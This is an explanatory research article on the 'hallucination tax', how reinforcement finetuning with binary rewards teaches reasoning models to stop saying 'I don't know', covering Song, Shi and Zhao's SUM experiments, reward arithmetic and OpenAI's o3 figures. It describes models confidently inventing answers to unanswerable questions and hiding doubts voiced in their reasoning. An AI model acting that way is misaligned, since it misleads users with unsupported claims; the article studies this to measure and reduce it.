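# The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning in Reasoning Models

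## Why might training on checkable answers teach a model not to say "I don't know"?

The hallucination tax is a side effect of a common way of training language models to reason. After practicing on problems with checkable answers, a model becomes less likely to decline a question that has no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) coined the name in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. In that paper, four models that had sometimes declined such questions answered almost all of them after this kind of training on competition mathematics.

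Hallucination here means a confident answer that is false or that the available information does not support. Song and colleagues give an example based on an old competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. Which number was erased? The answer is 7. Song and colleagues then used another model to delete the condition that the numbers begin with 1. The altered question has no single answer, because the numbers 1 to 69 without 7 fit the description and so do 27 to 44 without 37. A model that had gone through the standard training assumed that there were eighteen numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. A model whose training also included some unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

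### How reinforcement finetuning works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers then train it further, often by having it imitate example answers, which is called supervised finetuning (SFT). Reinforcement finetuning (RFT), which many papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs only problems with known solutions and a program to check the model's answers against them, not example answers to imitate.

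In each round of training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and checks it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that score above some baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable.

The usual score is the binary correctness reward, which gives 1 if the model's final answer matches the known solution, ignoring differences of format, and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward penalizes abstaining exactly as much as being wrong. The reward that Song and colleagues used for solvable problems likewise gave 0 for both a wrong answer and an unjustified "I don't know".

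Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, so even a one-in-a-hundred guess beats "I don't know", and a hopeless guess ties with it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. It compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. The argument mainly concerns the benchmarks developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is the training reward.

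### One update, with numbers

That argument identifies the best policy for getting a high score, but a training algorithm doesn't reason this way. It adjusts the model in response to the answers the model happens to produce, as a single update shows.

A model might answer one problem eight times, with three right answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know". If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting that average from each answer's reward gives its advantage, which is +0.625 for a right answer and −0.375 for either a wrong answer or the abstention. The advantage determines how strongly the update pushes the probability of that answer up or down.

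Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is distinctive in using the group's own average as the baseline. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G for k right answers among G. For three right answers among eight, it is about 0.48, so the advantages become +1.29 for the right answers and −0.77 for the rest. The plain subtraction above follows Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed to remove a bias that the division introduces. Both versions give the abstention the same advantage as the wrong answers.

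Song and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline for each answer. The exact advantages would change, but an abstention on a solvable problem would still earn 0. That reward is below the baseline whenever the value model predicts some chance of success, and at best equal to it.

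### Why abstention suffers more than error

Even if wrong answers and abstentions carry the same penalty, training can reduce abstentions more, because wrong answers more closely resemble right ones. Both right and wrong answers set up equations, work through them and commit to a final number. An update that makes the three right answers more probable also strengthens those shared steps, which partly raises the probability of future wrong answers. "I don't know" benefits less because it doesn't share the final step of committing to a result.

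The eight-answer example shows this asymmetry. The seven attempts have an average advantage of about +0.05, because the three correct answers at +0.625 slightly outweigh the four wrong ones at −0.375. The abstention has an advantage of −0.375. Training therefore reinforces answering overall, even though it penalises each wrong answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derived a rule that makes the point more general. They treat each response as a choice between two options and analyse GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. On a given problem, the expected push towards one option is

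(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (difference in average reward),

where n is the number of sampled answers and h is the probability that the model chooses that option. Their experiments concern rewards that pay something for the option that a program cannot check, such as "I don't know". Under the binary correctness reward that payment is zero, so the difference between answering and abstaining is simply p, the model's success rate when it does answer. It cannot be negative. The push is strongest while the model is evenly split between answering and abstaining, and it fades as abstention gets rare, because a group of eight attempts contains no abstention to compare them with. At no point does it turn round and favour abstention.

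Under the same rule, if the model never solves a problem, p is 0, every answer in the group earns 0, and the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 too. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also observe in *KARL* that, under a binary reward, groups containing only errors and abstentions give no training signal. The direct pressure against "I don't know" therefore comes entirely from problems that the model can sometimes solve, where abstaining was arguably a mistake anyway. If a model abstained only on problems it had no chance of solving, training would put no direct pressure on it to stop.

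In practice, training on checkable answers seems to stop a model from abstaining even when abstaining would be right. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on NaturalQuestions, a collection of factual questions, using GRPO and a binary reward. They report that abstention "plunges to zero early", while accuracy continued to rise after that. Before training, the model had abstained on some questions. Afterwards, it attempted every test question and got 43.7% of them wrong.

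### From solvable problems to unanswerable ones

All of this concerns questions that have an answer. An ordinary RFT training set contains only such questions, because the program needs a known solution to check against. The proof by Kalai and colleagues also does not cover the blackboard problem with its missing condition, because it assumes that some response would earn 1. When no answer is right, a guess and an abstention would both earn 0.

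The harm to a model's handling of unanswerable questions therefore depends on how the model generalises from its training. It might learn to answer only when a question gives enough information, or it might learn to answer every question. If every training question gives enough information, both habits earn the same rewards, so the training does not select between them. Testing is needed to find out which habit a model has learned.

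There is some reason to expect training on checkable answers to teach a broad habit of answering. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, training on one question also changes the odds that the model answers others, in proportion to how strongly the two questions push the model's parameters in the same direction. A competition problem with one clause missing closely resembles the complete one, so training on complete problems could have a large effect on whether the model answers incomplete ones. This is an inference from their approximation, and they did not measure the effect on questions of this kind.

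Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues more boldly for broad generalisation. He argues that GRPO on grade-school mathematics never rewards declining to answer, so the model learns to always produce a number and carries this behaviour into situations where it should decline. His main evidence is *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), in which reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more prone to tool hallucination. The cases he has in mind are those where a model invokes a software tool that it does not have. He says this happened even when the training consisted of mathematics problems without tools.

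If a habit can transfer that far, it is easier to believe that it makes the shorter step from solvable to unanswerable mathematics. But this is weaker evidence about the reward than Ravikumar suggests, because he also reports that the effect appeared when a change of prompt switched reasoning on, with no further training. A missing reward for declining cannot explain that. *The Reasoning Trap* locates the damage in the model's internal representations of whether tools are reliable, which may or may not amount to a habit of always answering.

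Song and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may learn not to say "I don't know" from reward models or preference data in which refusals are scarce or unrewarded. Their own experiment used a rule-based checker, with no reward model or preference data, so only the lack of reward for refusing can apply to it. They use "refusal" to mean abstaining because the answer is unknown or undetermined. Turning down a harmful request is a different behaviour with its own training.

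### Abstention, factual error and calibration

Much of the argument over whether reinforcement learning makes models "hallucinate more" conflates three changes that can happen independently. A model may lose the ability to abstain on unanswerable questions, give more false answers to answerable ones, or become less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Song and colleagues defined the hallucination tax as the loss of abstention on unanswerable questions.

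Even on answerable questions, abstention and error rates do not always move together. Gao and colleagues trained two models with the binary reward and tested them on NaturalQuestions. In the table below, "Before" means the original model with a prompt telling it to abstain when uncertain. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes abstentions.

| Model | Stage | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
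|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 63% |

Abstention fell to zero in both Llama and Qwen. Llama still gave fewer wrong answers than before, because it had rarely abstained and its accuracy improved a great deal. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions. Its right answers rose by 14 percentage points and its wrong answers by 18.5. Qwen therefore hallucinated more if measured by the number of false answers, but slightly less if measured by the share of its attempted answers that were false.

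Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from choices of this sort, since findings directly conflict only if the studies measured the same thing. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Yao and colleagues, who found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, with Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after SFT.

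The eight-answer example bears less directly on calibration than on error. A model could answer every question and still be well calibrated if, for example, it gave its wild guesses 10% confidence and one in ten turned out right. The binary correctness reward does not discourage this, because it ignores confidence and gives a lucky guess the same 1 as a well-founded answer. The reward directly discourages abstention but does not discourage good calibration in the same way, so whether training harms calibration is a separate empirical question.

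The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Damani and colleagues use ten bins to calculate ECE. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. Accuracy is 0.60, confidence is 0.90, and the ECE is 0.30. If the model also gives ten answers at 50% confidence and five are right, that bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence, and the ECE over all twenty answers drops to 0.15.

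The absolute value in ECE discards the sign, so a score of 0.30 could come from either an underconfident or an overconfident model. A model could also get a perfect score of 0 by giving every answer 60% confidence and being right 60% of the time, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader tell the good answers from the bad.

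## What did Song, Shi and Zhao test, and what did they find?

Song and colleagues trained four open models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions with no answer, to find out whether practice on solvable problems teaches a model to answer everything. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

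The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers. Song and colleagues held back 300 and trained on the rest with PPO for 200 updates. Each update used 1,024 attempts, one per problem, so training went through the collection about five times. They added an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know." if the model didn't know the answer, so a failure to abstain can't be blamed on a prompt that demanded a number.

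Three test sets contained only unanswerable questions:

- UMWP: 600 mathematical word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable.
- SelfAware: 1,032 factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?"
- SUM: 246 altered competition problems from the dataset that Song and colleagues built for the study.

The abstention rate is the share of questions for which the model's final boxed answer was "I don't know."

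### How SUM was built

Song and colleagues had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rewrite DeepScaleR problems so that they no longer had an answer. Their prompt described five kinds of alteration, with examples like these:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Key information deletion | Sponsors pay by the kilometre for a 5-kilometre race, and the new version omits the distance |
| Ambiguous key information | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
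| Unrealistic conditions | A machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes, not every 30 minutes |
| Unrelated objects | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has |
| Question deletion | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" becomes "How?" |

For each problem, o3-mini chose the alteration that fitted best or declined to make one. The prompt also told it to avoid giveaway words such as "missing", and to try solving its new version and change the problem again if it succeeded. This check depends on how well o3-mini can recognize that information is missing. In *TreeCut*, Ouyang (2025) generated unanswerable word problems by removing necessary conditions and found that o3-mini hallucinated on 44% of them in its worst case.

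Two of the researchers therefore reviewed 300 random samples by hand. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so they used o3-mini. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) confirm in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form published with the paper, that they used no outside annotators. 86.93% equals 246 out of 283, and the SUM test set also has 246 problems. The test set therefore probably consists of the problems that passed this review, and o3-mini probably declined to alter the other 17 of the 300 samples.

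The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519, where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Kappa can look low when reviewers accept nearly every problem, because chance agreement is then high. If each reviewer accepted about 87% of the problems, a kappa of 0.519 means they agreed on roughly 89%. The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, which makes the test set fairly trustworthy. The training problems were not screened this way. If the training problems have the same error rate, about one in eight of the "unanswerable" ones was faulty, and some of those still had an answer.

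### The blackboard problem, worked through

The blackboard problem shows how hard these judgements can be. Someone erases one number from a run of consecutive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. That is 602/17 in lowest terms, so the count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 17. Erasing one number moves the average by at most a half, so the original average was within a half of 35 7/17.

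If the numbers begin with 1, these facts mean they must run from 1 to 69, which gives a sum of 2,415. The 68 remaining numbers sum to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

Without that condition, there are four possibilities:

| Numbers written | Numbers remaining | Number erased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 68 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 51 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 34 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 17 | 37 |

A longer run would have to start below 1. The model with standard training gave the answer in the last row, and nothing in the question supports that choice over the other three.

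The model that had also trained on SUM correctly abstained, but it gave a wrong reason. It wrote that infinitely many combinations fit the description, when only four do. The reward depended only on the boxed words, so this reply would have received the same score as one with a correct explanation.

### How far abstention fell

After standard RFT, nine of the twelve abstention rates (four models on three test sets) were 0.02 or lower. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP (0.08) and SelfAware (0.09), and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on SelfAware (0.16).

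Song and colleagues report that the models' average abstention rate across the unanswerable sets was already low at the start of training, between 0 and 0.2. In their main example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on UMWP fell from 0.30 to 0.08, a drop of 22 percentage points, or 73% of the original rate. Even before training, this model failed to abstain on 70% of the unanswerable word problems, even though the prompt included an invitation to abstain.

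In the abstract of the version published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, Song and colleagues write that RFT could reduce refusal rates "by more than 80%". This must be a relative fall, because a model that started with an average refusal rate of at most 0.2 over three test sets cannot have started above 0.6 on any of them. The figure can't come from the three exceptions above, because they would have needed starting rates of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80 to fall by 80%, and those rates are too high for the averages. It must come from some of the nine cases that ended at 0.02 or lower, where a large percentage can describe a small change. For example, a fall from 0.06 to 0.01 is a reduction of 83%, but it affects only five questions in a hundred.

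The evidence for Llama is weaker. In the main results, its abstention rate is 0.00 or 0.01 on all three sets after standard RFT, but Song and colleagues' discussion of the training curves puts the rate at around 0.2 to 0.25 when SUM made up 0% or 1% of the data. If the higher figure were right, Llama would have lost little or nothing, since no model started much above 0.2. Song and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, and they report no error bars for the abstention rates and no repeated training runs, which matters more when the starting rates are this small.

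The study didn't include models trained on the same problems with supervised finetuning, so the fall alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. The test of the remedy helps narrow down the cause because it changed only which problems the models saw, keeping the models, the algorithm and the number of updates the same.

### Replacing a tenth of the training problems

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems, about 4,000, with unanswerable versions from SUM. These need a different rule for scoring, because there is no correct number to match. Song and colleagues defined the reward as follows:

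| Problem | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | – | 1 | 0 |

The next table gives abstention rates after standard RFT and after RFT with 10% SUM.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
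| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Song and colleagues say that this "substantially restores" abstention. That understates the effect on the three larger models, which ended up abstaining far more often than they had at the start. The training taught them to do something they had rarely done before. The result also shows that whether reinforcement learning erodes abstention depends on the training data.

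The smallest model barely changed on mathematics. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. With 10% SUM, each update contained about 100 unanswerable problems. A model that abstains on one in a hundred of them would be rewarded for abstaining about once per update, and hundreds of times for correct answers. When SUM made up 30% of the data, this model's average abstention rate rose to about 0.9.

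The losses in accuracy were mostly small. Song and colleagues tested each model on five sets of solvable problems, for twenty comparisons in total. Accuracy fell in fourteen, stayed the same in five and rose in one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 0.90 to 0.85 and Llama from 0.83 to 0.79. (The paper prints Llama's change as −0.01, which doesn't match its scores.) On MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems, the three Qwen models lost no accuracy and Llama lost 0.03.

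The largest losses were on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a 2023 competition, where the three Qwen models lost between 0.07 and 0.10. A loss of 0.10 is only four problems, although averaging over eight runs removes some of the noise. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most. It had hardly learned to abstain on mathematics, so wrongly declining solvable problems is unlikely to explain its loss. Chance or the smaller number of solvable training problems could account for it.

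### What the mixing ratio changes

Song and colleagues also tried replacing 1%, 30% and 50% of the training problems. At 1%, abstention was about the same as after standard training. At 50%, it reached 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.98 for Llama, but average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 across all the ratios.

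High abstention means less at the higher ratios, because the reward there can favour declining everything. Suppose that a model can't tell altered problems from intact ones. If a share u of the problems is unanswerable, and the model solves a given solvable problem with probability p, then answering earns (1 − u) × p on average and abstaining earns u. Abstaining therefore pays better whenever

p < u ÷ (1 − u).

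The threshold is 1 with 50% SUM, 0.43 with 30%, and 0.11 with 10%. At 50%, a model that had learned nothing about what makes a problem unanswerable would still do best by never answering. At 10%, always abstaining is the better strategy only on problems that the model almost never solves.

This makes the 10% result the most convincing one in the study. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP while getting 88% of GSM8K right. It therefore declined at most 12% of the solvable problems in GSM8K, so it must have been distinguishing the two kinds to a considerable degree. However, UMWP is fairly similar to the training data, because Song and colleagues adapted their five kinds of alteration from the work that introduced UMWP.

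### Did the models learn to recognise what they don't know?

Song and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models use their reasoning to assess their own uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge, and that this ability carries over from mathematics to factual questions. Their main evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an abstention rate of 0.99 on SelfAware without training on any factual questions.

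A model could also score close to 1 on SelfAware by learning to say "I don't know" to anything that doesn't look like a mathematics problem, because every answerable question in training was one. Such a model would refuse even answerable factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. Both 7B Qwen models did abstain more often on SelfAware than on the SUM problems that resembled their training, but this may simply be because SelfAware's questions are easier to recognise as unanswerable. For example, it takes no algebra to see that we can't answer where all aliens are. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the rate of over-abstention on answerable factual questions, which Song and colleagues don't report.

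Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, provide some of the missing numbers for a different training mixture, which included SUM problems. In one version of their training, Qwen3-4B's score on the unanswerable part of SelfAware rose from 53.9% to 96.5%. They also tested it on answerable questions:

| Test set | Stage | Right | Wrong | Neither |
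|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA | After | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA | Before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA | After | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, should consist mainly of abstentions. Wang and colleagues' model abstained on nearly all of SelfAware but still attempted about three quarters of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It abstained far more on SimpleQA, where it had almost never been right. But Wang and colleagues included TriviaQA questions in the training and gave a small reward for "I don't know", so their model had practice in deciding when to answer factual questions. The models trained only on mathematics had no such practice, and they may be refusing factual questions indiscriminately.

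A separate problem is that only the exact phrase counts as an abstention, so a model that boxed "not enough information" or ran out of space would score as if it had made up a number. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, show that this can matter. They gave 1,000 SUM problems to five reasoning models. The models abstained on 18% to 52% of the problems, hallucinated answers to 17% to 29%, and reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the remaining 31% to 54%, often because they kept returning to the same difficulty. Song and colleagues allowed at most 8,000 tokens, and 3,000 for the smallest model. Their models may have got stuck less often, but we can't tell from a low abstention rate how often a model invented an answer.

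Liu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that SUM training creates a new ability to detect flawed questions. The models they tested had often detected the flaw but continued reasoning. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models could produce "I don't know" at one of these interruptions for 19% to 47% of problems that had ended in a hallucinated answer, and for 53% to 85% of those where the response had never reached a conclusion. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could also separate answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

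If the same holds for the models in the original study, SUM may mainly have taught them to act on a signal they already had. The speed of learning fits this explanation. Song and colleagues found that the two instruction-trained models often reached their full abstention rate within the first 50 updates, though the base model Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150. In Wang and colleagues' training, false answers also dropped sharply before step 40, while accuracy climbed only later.

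The reward teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge only indirectly, because it still gives 0 for "I don't know" on a solvable problem, however far that problem is beyond the model. Let q be the probability, given what the model can tell from the question, that the problem is unanswerable, and let p be the probability that the model would solve the problem if it were intact. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × p, so abstaining is better when q is greater than p ÷ (1 + p). If the model would solve the intact problem 60% of the time, q must exceed 0.375, but if it would solve it 5% of the time, q need only exceed about 0.05. Being unlikely to solve a problem therefore strengthens the case for abstaining, but only if the model also suspects that the question is faulty. When the question is plainly sound, q is 0, and the reward favours guessing just as the standard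 one does.

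## Do OpenAI's o3 and later reasoning models show the same effect?

In April 2025, a month before Song and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both gave more false answers than the older o1. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. OpenAI trains these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the hallucination tax is an obvious possible explanation. The figures suggest that o3 declines to answer much less often than o1, but they can't show that reinforcement finetuning caused the difference.

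### The figures for o3, o4-mini and o1

OpenAI (2025) reports the models' accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA and on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If every attempted answer is either right or hallucinated, the two rates should then add up to 1, but for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 0.63. Most likely, both rates are shares of all questions, and o1 left the remaining 37% unanswered. In the table below, the "Right" and "Wrong" columns are OpenAI's figures, and the other three are derived from them assuming this is correct.

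| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
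| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The totals don't show whether o3 got right everything that o1 got right, but if it did, its additional answers were right about 41% of the time, compared with 75% for o1's answers. We would expect roughly this result if o3 had started to answer questions that o1 was too uncertain to answer.

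Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The binary correctness reward would count the 12 extra right answers and ignore the 17 extra wrong ones. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score higher on PersonQA, by 31 points to 26.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. It writes that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims as well as more false ones, and that the cause needs more research. It attributes o4-mini's hallucinations to the model's size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Knowing less explains why o4-mini got fewer questions right, but not why it kept answering. A model that knows less than o1 should decline more often, yet o4-mini declined less often on both tests, even on SimpleQA, where four in five of its answers were wrong.

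### Why o1 is a poor baseline

OpenAI trained all of its o-series models, including o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A comparison of o3 with o1 is therefore between two reinforcement-trained models. They may differ in the amount of this training, the reward, the underlying model or the data, which OpenAI describes only in general terms. Any of these differences could have changed how often o3 declines to answer.

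PersonQA and SimpleQA also can't measure the tax as Song and colleagues defined it, because their questions have answers. They can show whether a model declines when it doesn't know something, but not whether it notices that a question has no answer.

Two other results in OpenAI's report come closer to that. One is from BBQ, a test of social bias that includes ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't give enough information to answer and the correct response is "unknown". On these questions, o1 was right 96% of the time, o3 94% and o4-mini 82%. BBQ lists "unknown" as a choice, which makes abstaining easier than on an open question. Still, if o3 had lost the general ability to recognize missing information, its score would probably have fallen more than two percentage points below o1's.

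The other result comes from questions that a photograph can't answer, such as what job a woman in it has. When testers used adversarial versions of these questions, o3 declined 92% of the time and o1 82%. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to refuse such requests for safety, so the models were partly following a rule. But the result fits what Song and colleagues found when they added unanswerable problems to the training, which is that reinforcement-trained models can decline reliably when they are trained to.

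### Testing the same model before and after

Open models allow a better comparison because researchers can test a model before and after a stage of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or ask for an opinion, and others leave out essential information. In one example of missing information, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

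Their definition of abstention is broader than that of Song and colleagues, who required an exact phrase. A response counts if another language model judges that it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so its errors add some noise.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning finetuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, whose developers used supervised finetuning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, respectively, on reasoning traces. Neither model went through reinforcement finetuning for reasoning, though people often cite the figure as evidence against reinforcement learning.

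The result shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the damage. Traces that nearly always end in a definite answer may teach the same habit as a reward given only for definite answers. Reinforcement learning could also have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek used it to make R1, the model that R1 Distill imitates, so R1 could have learned the habit from its reward, and R1 Distill could have learned it from R1. The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

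More direct evidence comes from the Tülu 3 family of models. The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of each model after every stage of training. The first stage was supervised finetuning. The second, direct preference optimization, trained the model to favour the better of two responses. The third was reinforcement finetuning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. It used PPO, the same algorithm that Song and colleagues used. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each copy of the 8B model with the one before it and found that abstention fell after the reinforcement stage. Their results for the 70B model were consistent with this.

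This is the closest match to the original experiment in a model that other people trained for general use. Supervised finetuning and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of question, and reinforcement finetuning then lowered it. Both model sizes used the same training recipe, so they count as one case.

Supervised finetuning can also reduce abstention. On questions whose context lacks a key detail, the kind most like those in SUM, Tülu 3's abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised finetuning, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. If they are right, neither supervised finetuning nor reinforcement learning gave the model enough practice with questions it should not answer.

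### Longer reasoning without further training

Some of the difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones may come from the reasoning itself rather than from training. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1's reasoning at several points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention fell on the unanswerable word problems in UMWP and did not improve on a version of GSM8K with the context removed. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the extra reasoning must have caused these changes. Ravikumar similarly reported that tool hallucination increased when a prompt switched reasoning on.

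The effect isn't universal. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied o1's reasoning effort. o1 was one of the better models in their main comparison, although GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, abstained more reliably on average. After reinforcement learning, o1 abstained about as reliably as its contemporaries.

In the two finetuned models, the reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models may detect a flaw in a question and answer it anyway. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without greatly increasing unjustified abstentions. So at least part of what reasoning models lose seems to be the inclination to abstain, which an instruction can partly restore.

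### Factual accuracy after reasoning training

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models trained with supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement finetuning were more accurate than their counterparts in all four cases. Models trained with only one of the two stages were mostly less accurate. The table gives some of their results, with the non-reasoning counterpart first.

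| Reasoning training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RFT | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then RFT | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| RFT only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RFT only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RFT only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
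| SFT only | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| SFT only | R1 Distill Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

The apparent conflict arises because Yao and colleagues treat higher accuracy as less hallucination. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between a false answer and an abstention, so a model that guessed instead of abstaining would score higher by getting a few more questions right. By their standard, o3 hallucinates less than o1, since it got more questions right on both of OpenAI's tests. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 4.7 points on SimpleQA could have come with more false answers or fewer, so it doesn't contradict the fall in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in Tülu 3.

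The improvements are also weaker evidence about training than the labels suggest. Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model, because they couldn't run the base version. They also compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. This second comparison can show whether reasoning helps a model recall facts, but not what reinforcement learning did to the model, because both sets of answers come from the same trained parameters.

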